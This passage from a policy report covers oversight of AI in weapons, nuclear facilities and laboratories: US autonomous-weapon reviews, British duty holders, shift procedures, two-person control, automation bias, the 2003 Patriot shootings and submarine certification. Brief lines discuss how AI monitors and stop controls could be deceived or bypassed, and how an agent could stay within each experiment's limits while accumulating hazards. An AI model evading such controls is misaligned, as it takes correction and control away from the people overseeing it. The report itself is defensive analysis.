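Nominal review should therefore not lower the rating. A project that cannot show how many mistakes its reviewers catch should rate the advisory model at index 1, as if it could fire. Some projects would pay for checks that turn out to be unnecessary, but they could earn the lower rating later by running the exercise.

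The exercise would also have to continue after deployment, since people tend to trust a model more as they use it. GAO surveyed officials from ten Pentagon AI projects, including some that identify targets automatically. Eisner reported that six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment.

### The senior review of autonomous weapons

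MIL-STD-882 covers everything from trucks to missiles. Some weapons that choose their own targets need a further approval under Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The first version required a review without explaining how to get one. Paul Scharre, a researcher on military AI, told Breaking Defense that the 2023 edition supplied the procedure. The Pentagon also set up a working group to help the senior officials who review these weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

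The senior review applies to weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A weapon counts as autonomous even if an operator watches and can stop it. If an operator chooses the target and the weapon only carries out the attack, the directive calls it semi-autonomous. The firing version of the recognition model therefore needs the senior review unless an exemption applies, and the advisory version does not.

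The review takes place twice, before formal development begins and again before the weapon reaches the forces, and three officials must approve the weapon each time. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer, take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second. The under secretary for research and engineering also oversees the Pentagon's waiver board.

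Before development, the officials examine the design, the test plans and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they need results. The main points to demonstrate are:

- Commanders and operators can exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force.
- The weapon finishes its attack within the time and area they intended, and otherwise stops or asks for new instructions.
- Safeguards against failure, tampering and hacking keep unintended attacks unlikely and limit their consequences.
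- Realistic tests, including likely enemy countermeasures, show that the weapon is reliable.
- Trained operators can understand what the weapon is doing and know how to switch it on and off.
- The AI follows the Pentagon's ethical principles, and lawyers have completed their review.

The directive sets no maximum error rate. Tests must be more demanding when an unintended attack could cause more harm, but the three officials decide what threshold is sufficient. That flexibility is reasonable for a directive that covers both small drones and large missiles, but outsiders cannot tell what level of evidence the officials have accepted.

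A weapon may need a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those of the approved version, because the earlier approval no longer covers it. As at a nuclear facility, small updates could add up without any one triggering a review.

### What is exempt

Several kinds of autonomous weapon are exempt from the senior review. One exemption covers human-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks, as long as they target objects such as missiles or drones rather than people. A similar exemption covers weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles. Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, for instance by jamming a drone's radio, are also exempt. The directive does not cover mines or cyber weapons. Michael Horowitz, who then headed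 the responsible policy office, told DefenseScoop that other policies already covered cyber systems.

If the army used the armoured vehicle's gun to shoot down incoming drones under the crew's supervision, it could therefore avoid the senior review. The exemption makes sense because a missile may arrive before a person could approve the shot. But shells that miss a drone can hit people, and the ordinary risk rating still has to address that danger. More such weapons are likely. In November 2026 Hegseth issued guidance to shorten the approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026).

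A larger gap concerns software that selects targets for people to approve. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. This fits the way a gunner can accept every recommendation and so leave the decision to the software. But three senior officials could not review every program that sorts intelligence, so it might be better to choose programs for senior review by testing the people who check their recommendations. If those people failed to catch most of the mistakes planted in a test, the software would go to senior review as though nobody were checking it.

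The directive requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgement by deciding where and when to switch on an autonomous weapon, which may then choose its targets alone. Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than this. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon official as saying that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when forces use autonomous capabilities.

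### The overdue update and waivers

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* requires the Pentagon to review the directive every year, but the first update, due on 3 September, was still not public by early December. The Pentagon may have finished it without announcing it, but the latest public edition is from 2023, so outsiders cannot tell what, if anything, has changed. Vincent reported deadlines for the Autonomous Warfare Command's commander, career paths and legal powers, but none for the directive.

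The definitions will be worth checking when the new text appears, because a small change in wording could have large effects. If "selecting" a target came to include approving a whole list in advance, for example, more weapons would count as semi-autonomous and avoid the review. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for updating the definitions and keeping the basic approach.

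The 2023 directive lets the deputy secretary of defense waive the senior review when the military need is urgent, but the legal review must still take place. U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* requires the defense secretary to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of issuing any waiver under the directive or its successor. The notice must give the reason, describe the weapon or technology and state how long the waiver should last. It must be unclassified, but the secretary can put details in a classified annex. The section also adds legal reviews to the Pentagon's reports to Congress on which lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

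Congress will receive these notices after a waiver is granted, possibly once the weapon is in use, and the section gives the committees no power to block the waiver. The duty to notify also doesn't apply to a weapon that the Pentagon has classed as semi-autonomous or exempt, because such a weapon needs no waiver. It is less clear whether the duty applies if the waiver board uses its own powers to set the directive aside. Congress presumably wanted to hear about that too, but a lawyer could argue that the board's decision isn't a waiver "under" the directive.

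### The British route

Britain's main rules for military AI are in Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It covers AI systems, including office software and weapons, from planning to retirement. Project teams must set requirements, manage data, test the system, assess its ethical risks and plan how to monitor it. The ministry's existing safety rules still apply, so a dangerous system also needs a safety case.

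The British standard for human involvement is about as broad as the American one. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, quotes it as "appropriate human oversight". Neither phrase specifies how often a reviewer should catch a mistake.

JSP 936 gives each major part of the ministry a responsible AI senior officer, who is accountable for whether that organisation follows the AI rules and can ask a project for its ethical assessment or test plan. When an activity, such as a military exercise, poses a significant risk to life, a duty holder is responsible for accepting that risk, rather than the senior officer. The duty holder is a named person who is legally and personally accountable for the risk.

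Duty holders work at three levels. A delivery duty holder, often the commander of a unit or station, manages the activity from day to day. An operating duty holder is responsible for a larger area, and a senior duty holder usually heads the service or organisation. Each must keep the risk tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, which means taking further precautions until the money, time and effort they require would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. A duty holder who cannot do this must stop the activity or refer the decision upwards. After the review of the Nimrod crash criticised the military for spreading responsibility for safety among too many people, the military adopted this system for aviation.

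If a British unit tested the recognition model on a firing range, the AI officer would want to know whether the project had followed JSP 936. The delivery duty holder would need more specific information, such as how often the model mistakes a range vehicle for a target and what stops the gun if it does. If the supplier updates the model, the duty holder should suspend firing until new tests are complete, even if the AI officer does not object to the paperwork.

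A commander named as duty holder may know little about AI and have to rely on the supplier's tests. Fear of blame can also lead people to demand more paperwork that makes nothing safer. Naming duty holders works only if they get independent technical advice and can stop an exercise without damaging their careers.

### Whether a named person signs for the risk

Both countries require someone to accept the risk, but they choose that person differently. The United States assigns the decision to a post according to the level of risk. An identifiable official signs for each hazard, and three more approve an autonomous weapon, but none of them has to run the unit that uses it. All four may have moved to other jobs by the time a retrained model makes a fatal mistake. If a risk has grown, their successors must accept it again, but this depends on someone noticing the increase.

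In Britain, the duty holder is responsible for the activity as long as it continues and, on leaving, hands that responsibility to a named successor. This suits AI better, because a model can become riskier after approval through an update, a new location or growing trust among its users. The American rules better match the signatory's seniority to the size of the risk, and a programme manager can look up in a table who has to sign.

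The British advantage is less certain in combat, because duty holding mainly deals with accidents in activities that the military controls, such as flying, diving and training. If the recognition model leads a gunner to destroy a civilian car in war, the commander who ordered the attack has duties under the law of armed conflict, and it may be unclear how much of the risk the duty holder had accepted.

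## Operating procedures and human authority in control rooms, command posts and laboratories

Once an official has accepted a system's risk, daily safety depends on the system's operators. They keep within fixed limits, follow written procedures, brief the next shift and stop when something looks wrong. Officials often approve AI systems on the assumption that operators will catch the systems' mistakes. Whether operators can depends partly on what their procedures let them see and do.

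### Limits that come with an instruction

A technical safety requirement, such as the plutonium building's minimum pressure difference of 25 pascals, specifies an action that staff on shift must take and a deadline for taking it.

| If this happens | Staff must | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The pressure difference falls below 25 pascals | Stop handling plutonium and close open containers | At once |
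| It has not recovered | Leave the workrooms | 15 minutes |
| The standby fan breaks down | Stop handling plutonium | 1 hour |
| The three-monthly test of the pressure switch is overdue | Treat the switch as broken | At once |

Staff don't have to work out the cause or judge how serious the problem is, because engineers did that earlier, when they had time. If the pressure difference drops to 24 pascals, the crew stops work even if the AI adviser predicts that it will recover within two minutes. The prediction may well be right. But if the crew could keep working because of it, the limit would depend on the model, and the safety analysis assumed that any of the model's predictions could be wrong.

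A facility can also set limits on when the adviser can be used. For example, if it loses the reading from a gauge for ten minutes, operators might have to switch it off and run the fans at a fixed speed. The trigger should be something staff can measure, because an instruction to stop using the adviser "if it seems unreliable" leaves the decision to people who may have learned to trust it.

### Running a shift with an AI adviser

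The U.S. Department of Energy's *Conduct of Operations* (2026) sets the rules for running a shift at nuclear facilities in hazard categories 1 to 3. This order replaced one from 2010 as part of a wider rewrite of the department's directives. Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026) lists about 58 directives revised or cancelled by 13 August, 34 of them in the laboratory's own contract, and says that modernising them does not weaken safety. The department's Office of Nuclear Energy has had a separate version, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Conduct of Operations* (2025), since August 2025.

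The 2026 order does not mention AI, but several of its requirements would affect the ventilation adviser. Operators must respond promptly to their instruments and use several to establish a value, so they should read the pressure gauges themselves and not only the adviser's summary. When a second qualified person has to verify a damper's position, looking at the adviser's screen does not count as an independent check.

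The order also regulates "operator aids", such as a card of fan settings taped beside a control panel. Each aid needs a technical evaluation, management approval and periodic review, and it may serve only as a convenience. An AI adviser's recommendations are similar to these aids, but it produces new ones every few minutes, so nobody can approve each in advance. Managers could instead approve a fixed set of recommendations and have ordinary software block the rest.

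A facility must control who approves, posts and changes its electronic documents, including written procedures. If an operator asks a chatbot for step 7 of the start-up procedure and gets a paraphrase, the operator is working from a version that nobody approved. It would be safer for the chatbot to open the approved page. If the chatbot's advice conflicts with the procedure, the operator should follow the procedure, or stop and ask for a change.

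Shift handover must pass on both information and responsibility. Suppose the day crew rejected three recommendations because one gauge was reading high. If they don't tell the night crew, the night crew may accept a fourth based on the same reading. The handover should therefore include rejected advice, the model version and any action an AI agent has scheduled. Operators must also keep a log and correct errors in it without hiding the original entry. An AI system could draft the log, but that log would be poor evidence of the system's own mistakes.

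Unlike the 2010 order, the new one has no separate sections on technical procedures or operator qualification, although Part 830 still requires training and approved instructions at nuclear facilities. Operators typically qualify by passing an examination and showing a qualified colleague that they can do the job. Where an AI advises them, they should also show that they can spot bad advice and run the fans without the AI. They would have to repeat this demonstration regularly, since people lose skills they rarely use.

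### Authority to stop

The department's worker safety rule, Part 851, has long let workers stop work when they find a serious hazard. They may also refuse a task if they reasonably believe that it could kill or seriously injure them and that there is no time to raise the problem through normal procedures. A technician can use this authority against a manager's wishes, and should be able to use it against an AI system too.

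Stopping an AI system safely requires a switch that works whatever the software is doing, and equipment that is safe once the software has stopped. If a technician halts an AI agent while a sample is heating, the furnace may stay on. Engineers need to define a safe state for each stage of the work, and staff need to practise reaching it.

The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill by Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed, would require military AI systems to have a means for people to disengage or deactivate them if they behave in unintended or illegal ways. It would also require the systems to be readily understandable to trained operators. The bill does not specify how quickly the shutdown must work or whether an operator needs a superior's permission to use it.

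### Two-person control of nuclear weapons

In the US armed forces, at least two authorised people must be present whenever anyone is with a nuclear weapon, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong or unauthorised. They must also belong to a reliability programme that monitors their health and behaviour, and supervisors can remove them from duty. Two officers in an underground launch centre must act together to launch a missile, and normally a crew in another centre must do the same.

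An AI monitor could be a useful extra check in a two-person procedure, but it should not replace either person, because the one who remains might be able to deceive it or switch it off unnoticed. AI can also weaken the check when both people are present. Suppose each person misses a wrong step once in 100 times. If their errors are independent, both will miss it once in 10,000 times. If both follow the same AI-generated checklist and it is wrong, they may miss the mistake nearly every time.

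Two-person control covers access to weapons and the execution of orders. The president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons, and launch crews check only that the order is authentic. Two-person control is therefore not designed to catch the error if a false warning convinces the president to launch.

### What US law and policy require

Section 1638 of the FY2025 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the main statute on AI and nuclear weapons. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* describes it as a policy that AI should not undermine nuclear safeguards. The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* quotes the text, under which AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" when forces carry out the president's decisions on nuclear use. The section is weaker than a ban because Congress titled it a "sense of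 Congress" and wrote "should" instead of "must".

Executive policy covers more, but a president can change it without Congress. In May 2026 the Trump administration told the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that it would "in all cases" keep a human in the loop for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The word "informing" extends the promise to warnings and intelligence. The statement partly replaces the explicit ban that ended with Biden's framework. The Pentagon is also reviewing its nuclear strategy instead of conducting a formal posture review, which it last completed in 2022, according to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026).

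A firmer rule in the Senate committee's June draft of the fiscal 2027 defence act would have prohibited the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, the Arms Control Association reported. Software could still have assessed a warning and ranked the president's options, as long as a person made the decision. The draft left out a ban on AI in nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed separately. The House committee's version was less specific and deferred more to the Pentagon. The negotiated text of the act is not yet law.

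France, Britain and the United States committed in 2022 to human control of all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025, *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*). The United States removed this wording from its 2023 declaration on military AI because allies thought the subject needed more discussion. In 2024, more than 60 countries, including Pakistan, endorsed the same wording in a non-binding document. China did not endorse it, but Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden that year that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Su and colleagues argue that governments should now decide how much human control they require and where AI may not be used at all.

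Existing early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches, and AI could change how officers process and verify sensor data, according to Agahi (2026) in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*. In *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, the Federation of American Scientists expects AI to arrive first in warning sensors and decision-support tools. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for every nuclear-armed state to conduct a fail-safe review to identify ways that an accident, a mistake or an unauthorised act could lead to nuclear use.

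### How national laboratories authorise hazardous work

Laboratories take on new tasks more often than control rooms, which repeat the same ones. Energy Department laboratories manage the changing work with a five-step cycle called integrated safety management. Staff define the work, analyse its hazards, choose controls, work within those controls and use what they learn to improve the next job. A manager authorises the work before it starts.

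For example, a manager might allow two named chemists to heat up to 10 grams of certain metal oxides to 1,000°C in a ventilated furnace. The chemists can vary the recipe within those bounds. The analysis does not cover adding an ingredient that gives off toxic gas, so they would need a new authorisation for that. The arrangement relies on the chemists noticing that they are about to leave the approved range.

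### Pathogens

Work with dangerous pathogens requires approval of the experiment, the place and the people. Under guidelines from the National Institutes of Health, an institutional biosafety committee reviews research with engineered genetic material. It has at least five members, two of them from outside the institution.

Stricter rules apply to "select agents", a federally listed group that includes Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax. A laboratory must register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the Department of Agriculture before holding them. Staff need an FBI security check and then government approval for access. Some experiments, such as making a listed microbe resistant to a drug that doctors use against it, need separate federal approval. The laboratory must also name a responsible official, who has the authority and duty to ensure that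 it follows the rules.

These rules also apply to the military. In 2019 the CDC halted select-agent work at the army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, after finding that staff had not followed procedures and that there were problems with wastewater treatment.

The select-agent rules control which individuals have access to an agent, meaning they can handle it or get hold of it. If an AI system instructs a robot to move a vial, the FBI cannot vet the software, so the sensible reading is that anyone who can instruct or alter the AI system has access. That could include a supplier's engineer who works remotely and whom the responsible official has never met. A laboratory that can't identify all of these people should not connect the AI system to the robot.

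### When an AI agent chooses the next experiment

Berkeley Lab's A-Lab is a well-documented example of automated research, though it works with inorganic powders rather than pathogens. Software proposes a recipe, and robots weigh, mix and heat the ingredients. An X-ray instrument measures the product, a machine-learning model identifies it, and if the yield is too low, another algorithm chooses a new recipe. In 2023 the developers reported that the system had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Outside chemists disputed some of the identifications and argued that the compounds were not new. The dispute matters for safety because a laboratory that misidentifies what it has made may misjudge how dangerous it is.

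A-Lab tried about 350 recipes in that period, roughly 20 a day. At five minutes each, one chemist could review a day's recipes in less than two hours. If a larger facility ran 2,000 experiments a day, the same review would take 21 people working eight-hour shifts, and most of what they read would be routine.

At that scale, each approval has to cover a range of experiments. A manager can set the permitted ingredients, quantities, temperatures and equipment, and separate software can reject anything outside the range. The software should also keep running totals, because an agent could stay within the limit on every experiment and still fill a waste container with chemicals that react with each other. People would then review only the proposals outside the range and a random sample of the rest. For pathogens, the range should be very narrow, since a small genetic change can matter more than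 a large change in temperature.

The Genesis Mission will make this decision more common. President Trump's executive order of November 2025 launched the mission and directed the Energy Department to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and AI agents in one platform. The order also gave the energy secretary 240 days to review which laboratories could run AI-directed experiments in robotic facilities, and which technical and operational standards they would need. Those standards are the obvious place to specify who approves the range and who can change it. The mission aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade, which creates some pressure to make the ranges wide.

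The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) lists a pilot programme for a cloud laboratory. Researchers run the equipment in such a laboratory remotely, so the person who approves an experiment may never have seen the room.

### Automation bias

People who use automated advice tend to check less for themselves, which psychologists call automation bias. It leads to errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system gave no warning, and errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it.

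The best measurements of how AI affects human judgement come from medicine. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, reviews them for nuclear regulators who may soon use AI to read safety documents. In one randomised study across 13 US states, clinicians diagnosed written cases with and without AI. Accurate AI raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points. When clinicians also saw explanations of the biased AI's reasoning, their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the improvement was not statistically significant. On these figures, AI would lower accuracy overall if it were biased in more than 20 to 28% of uses.

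In other studies, clinicians changed a right answer to a wrong one 6 to 11% of the time after seeing automated advice. When researchers deliberately gave trainee doctors wrong computer readings of heart traces, the doctors' accuracy fell from 57% to 48%. Pilots in a flight simulator shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, although they had said they would not.

Experience reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. In the experiments Stein cites, teams responded no better than individuals to problems that the automation had failed to flag. Practice with deliberately introduced failures works better than a warning that failures are possible.

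AI advice can still improve human decisions. In another trial, GPT-4 raised doctors' accuracy on chest pain cases from 47% to 65% in one group of patients and from 63% to 80% in another. A clinic can reasonably accept some new errors for a gain like that. A plutonium building or a missile battery has less reason to, because a single error there can outweigh the benefit of years of slightly better advice. There is also little direct evidence from nuclear work, so the medical percentages should not be applied directly to a control room.

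### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. Its radar tracks objects, and its software classifies them partly by speed, flight path and whether they answer an electronic identification signal. In automatic mode the system fires unless the crew stops it, while in semi-automatic mode the crew gives the order to fire.

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile. These missiles home in on radars, so the classification made the aircraft appear to be a threat to the battery. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing both airmen. Ten days later, after the system reported a ballistic missile, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot.

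The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss found several causes. The software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were based on missiles from all over the world, although the threat from Iraq was narrower. The Tornado's identification equipment was probably not working. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had little outside information. The army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, but had not focused on teaching them to recognise false alarms. If this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

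In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's identification systems had worked poorly, that batteries did not share a reliable picture of the sky, and that operation had been too automatic for the conditions. The army had prepared for heavy missile attacks, but the batteries faced nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly flights, the system was likely to misclassify at least one, even if such errors were very rare. The board called for operators to have more control, supported by new software, displays and training.

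Stein cites an analysis that identifies unwarranted trust in the classifications as a primary contributing factor, and attributes that trust more to development, training and organisational culture than to the individual crews. This seems fair, although trust was only part of the problem. A more sceptical crew would still have seen a missile apparently heading for them, with a minute to act and nobody else to ask.

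### What a human check needs

A person can catch a system's mistake only with enough time, information from another source, the skill to interpret it and the freedom to refuse. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had all of these to some degree in September 1983, when a warning system reported five American missiles. He judged the report false, and it later turned out that the satellite had detected sunlight on clouds.

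| Condition | Patriot crew, 2003 | Petrov, 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | About a minute | Several minutes |
| Separate information | Very little | No confirmation from ground radar |
| Skill | Little practice with false alarms | Knew that the system was new and doubted it |
| Freedom to refuse | Trained to fire early, and apparently under attack | Could report a false alarm |

AI can give commanders more time by processing a warning faster, provided they do not shorten the deadline in response. In a 2022 statement, France, Britain and the United States promised procedures that would give leaders enough time to gather information and consider what to do. A useful test is to compare how long a proper check takes in an exercise with the time available in a real alert.

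Separate **information**, which the army's gunners also needed, would here mean radar data that the model summarising the satellite data has not processed.

Operators will find it hard to keep the skill to overrule a system if the system does most of the work. The Arms Control Association reported that the Senate committee's draft would have the Pentagon assess how AI affects essential military skills. Regular exercises with the AI switched off would test those skills more directly.

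An operator's freedom to refuse a recommendation depends on what happens to those who refuse. In experiments that Stein describes, people who felt personally accountable made fewer errors of both kinds, but following procedure alone did not offer the same protection. Holding operators accountable is unfair, and probably useless, if refusing a recommendation damages their careers. The Pentagon's strategy adds further pressure by tying future funding partly to how much people use a system.

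If any of these conditions is missing, a safety case should give little or no credit for the human check. Operators can't create the conditions by themselves, since others design the display, write the contract and set the pace. Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes dividing the duties for military AI agents among five kinds of institution:

- Developers build the means of control into the agent.
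- Procurement agencies set requirements and check them before buying.
- Commanders follow the control procedures during missions.
- National regulators set standards, audit compliance and enforce accountability.
- International bodies develop norms and verify that states keep to treaties.

This division of responsibility would stop developers and buyers from leaving every problem to the operator. It assumes a national regulator that can audit the armed forces and enforce its findings, but the Pentagon mostly audits its own AI.

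## Technical audit and certification

A facility with good limits, procedures and training can still drift away from them without anyone deciding to. Auditors look for that drift, and certifiers use the audit results to decide whether staff may put equipment into service. The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, is the fullest example of both auditing and certification. The Navy started it after a disaster whose probable cause had already shown up in an inspection.

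### The loss of the Thresher

The nuclear-powered submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive off New England on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people on board. Nobody knows the exact cause. The navy's best reconstruction is in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003), testimony to Congress by the officer then responsible for SUBSAFE's technical requirements.

The submarine had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. At least one probably failed and flooded the engine room, and the crew could not reach the equipment that would have stopped the water. Salt spray short-circuited electrical components, the reactor shut down, and the submarine lost propulsion. Compressed air should then have emptied the ballast tanks and lifted the submarine to the surface, but ice probably blocked the air pipes.

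During the submarine's last stay in the shipyard, inspectors tested 145 of the joints with ultrasound, then a new technique, and found 14% below standard. At that rate, more than 400 of the 3,000 joints could have been faulty. But the yard did the tests on the understanding that they would not delay the submarine, and the inspectors had no power to keep it in port.

### A narrow purpose and hard evidence

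The navy created SUBSAFE less than two months later. Its only purpose is to give "maximum reasonable assurance" that a submarine stays watertight and can recover if it floods. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and reactors. Engineers draw a boundary around the structures, systems and components that matter for this purpose and record it in reference books, so a worker can look up whether a job falls under the rules. The boundary would include a seawater valve but not a galley oven.

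Inside the boundary, certification depends on objective quality evidence. A Pentagon facilities standard, *UFC 4-390-01* (2003), defines such evidence as a statement of fact about the quality of a product or service, based on observations, measurements or tests. A weld record with a test reading and the worker's signature qualifies, unlike a foreman's assurance that the welder is excellent. According to Sullivan, work without such evidence cannot be certified, however good it is. The navy keeps the evidence for the life of the submarine.

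When a shipyard finishes building or overhauling a submarine, the programme manager collects the evidence required by a formal checklist and presents it to a senior official, who decides whether sea trials may begin. After the trials, a second review decides whether the submarine may operate without restrictions. From then on, anyone who opens a certified system must record the work, restore the system to its certified condition and sign for it.

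The navy added regular inspections for wear in 1969, after it considered running the USS Queenfish for an extra year before its overhaul and tests gave surprisingly poor results, according to *SUBSAFE*, a NASA presentation by Lloyd (2006). Engineers also review all temporary departures from the rules together before major events such as sea trials. NAVSEA's *SUPSHIP Operations Manual* (2019), a guide for the navy's shipyard supervisors, explains that defects that are acceptable one at a time can be dangerous in combination.

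### Two audits and three authorities

SUBSAFE has two main kinds of audit. A certification audit checks a planned sample of the work, evidence and installed equipment for one submarine, and might find a valve with no test record. A functional audit checks whether the procedures and practices of an organisation, such as a shipyard, an engineering office or the navy's own headquarters, can produce work that qualifies. It might find that a shipyard's filing system loses one test record in fifty, which would affect every submarine there.

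Three separate authorities share the decisions. The programme manager is responsible for cost, schedule and compliance. The technical authority sets the engineering standards and approves any departure from them. The safety and quality assurance office manages SUBSAFE and runs the audits. All three take part when the programme manager presents the evidence, and each can stop the process until someone resolves a problem. *Submarine Safety in the U.S. Navy* (Eccles, 2013), a set of slides by a later chief engineer, calls this "separation of powers".

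Because the navy separates its three authorities, a programme manager who is six months late cannot waive a weld standard. The Pentagon's arrangements for AI lack this separation, since the official who leads model assessment works for the one who set up the waiver board. The navy's three authorities all belong to one command, however, so separating them protects against schedule pressure better than against a mistake the whole command shares. NASA's *NNBE Interim Report* (2002), which compared submarine safety with human space flight, suggested that NASA consider the navy's model for checking compliance.

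### What the loss record proves

Between 1915 and 1963 the navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes, about one every three years. In the next four decades it lost one, the USS Scorpion, in 1968. The Scorpion was not SUBSAFE-certified, and the navy believes the programme would not have prevented its loss. The navy has never lost a certified submarine at sea. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* calls the programme "wildly successful".

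The comparison is too generous, because Lloyd's list of losses begins with the primitive boats of the First World War era. A fairer starting point is the end of the Second World War. The navy lost three submarines in the next 18 years, and at that rate it would have lost about seven more in the 40 years after 1963. If losses occur at random at that rate, the chance of losing no more than one in those 40 years would have been about 1%.

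However, only one of those three losses, that of the USS Thresher, resembles the accidents that SUBSAFE addresses. The USS Cochino sank after a battery fire and the USS Stickleback after a collision. At a rate of one such loss in 18 years, the chance of none in the next 40 would have been about 11% even if nothing had improved. Submarine design and crew training also changed over those decades. The record is consistent with SUBSAFE working, but it is weaker evidence than the usual before-and-after comparison suggests.

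The record is also weak evidence of how well the programme is working at any given time. No certified submarine had sunk by the mid-1980s, but reviews at that time found complacency, a lax attitude to parts of the submarines' configuration, and staff who had begun to treat requirements as goals. The safety office became an independent organisation only in September 1985, so more than half of the 40-year record comes from before the authorities were fully separated.

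An auditor who reads only the paperwork cannot tell a well-forged test record from a genuine one, so auditors should sometimes repeat a test themselves. The director of metallurgy at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified strength and toughness results for 32 years, according to the Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022). The false results covered about half the steel castings that the foundry made for the navy and affected 30 submarines. A laboratory employee noticed altered test cards in 2017.

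The problems that SUBSAFE's own checks found, on the Queenfish and in the 1980s, are better evidence for the method than the number of submarines lost, because they show inspectors finding faults before anyone died. SUBSAFE does not make the rest of the navy safe. *US Navy reports highest number of Class A aviation, afloat mishaps* (Ceder, 2026) reported a ten-year high in the most serious accidents involving aircraft and vessels. The navy also removed the three top officers of a submarine after it reportedly ran aground (*U.S. Navy Removes Command Triad From Attack Sub After a Reported Grounding*, The Maritime Executive, 2026), though navigation is outside SUBSAFE's purpose.

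### The Nimrod safety case

The Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod surveillance aircraft and all 14 people on board over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006. Haddon-Cave (2017), the lawyer who led the official inquiry, described how fuel had leaked onto hot pipes and caught fire in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence project team drew up the Nimrod aircraft's safety case, with QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. The work took four years. The inquiry's report, also titled *The Nimrod Review* (2009), judged the safety case "virtually worthless as a safety tool", as quoted in Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*.

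BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards in the Nimrod safety case "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and the fire hazard that destroyed XV230 was among these unresolved entries, according to Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. Those involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Proper work on the safety case would have prevented the loss, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

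Under SUBSAFE's rules, a submarine cannot be certified if evidence is missing, whereas the Nimrod fleet kept flying with its analysis unfinished. But an audit that only checked whether the aircraft matched its drawings might not have prevented the accident, because the hot pipe was part of the design. SUBSAFE's requirements came largely from an accident that engineers had already studied. The Nimrod team had to foresee a fatal accident, and teams assessing a new AI system usually have to do the same.

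According to *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the ministry accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, including an independent airworthiness authority, duty holders and a new approach to safety cases.

### How Energy Department inspectors audit software

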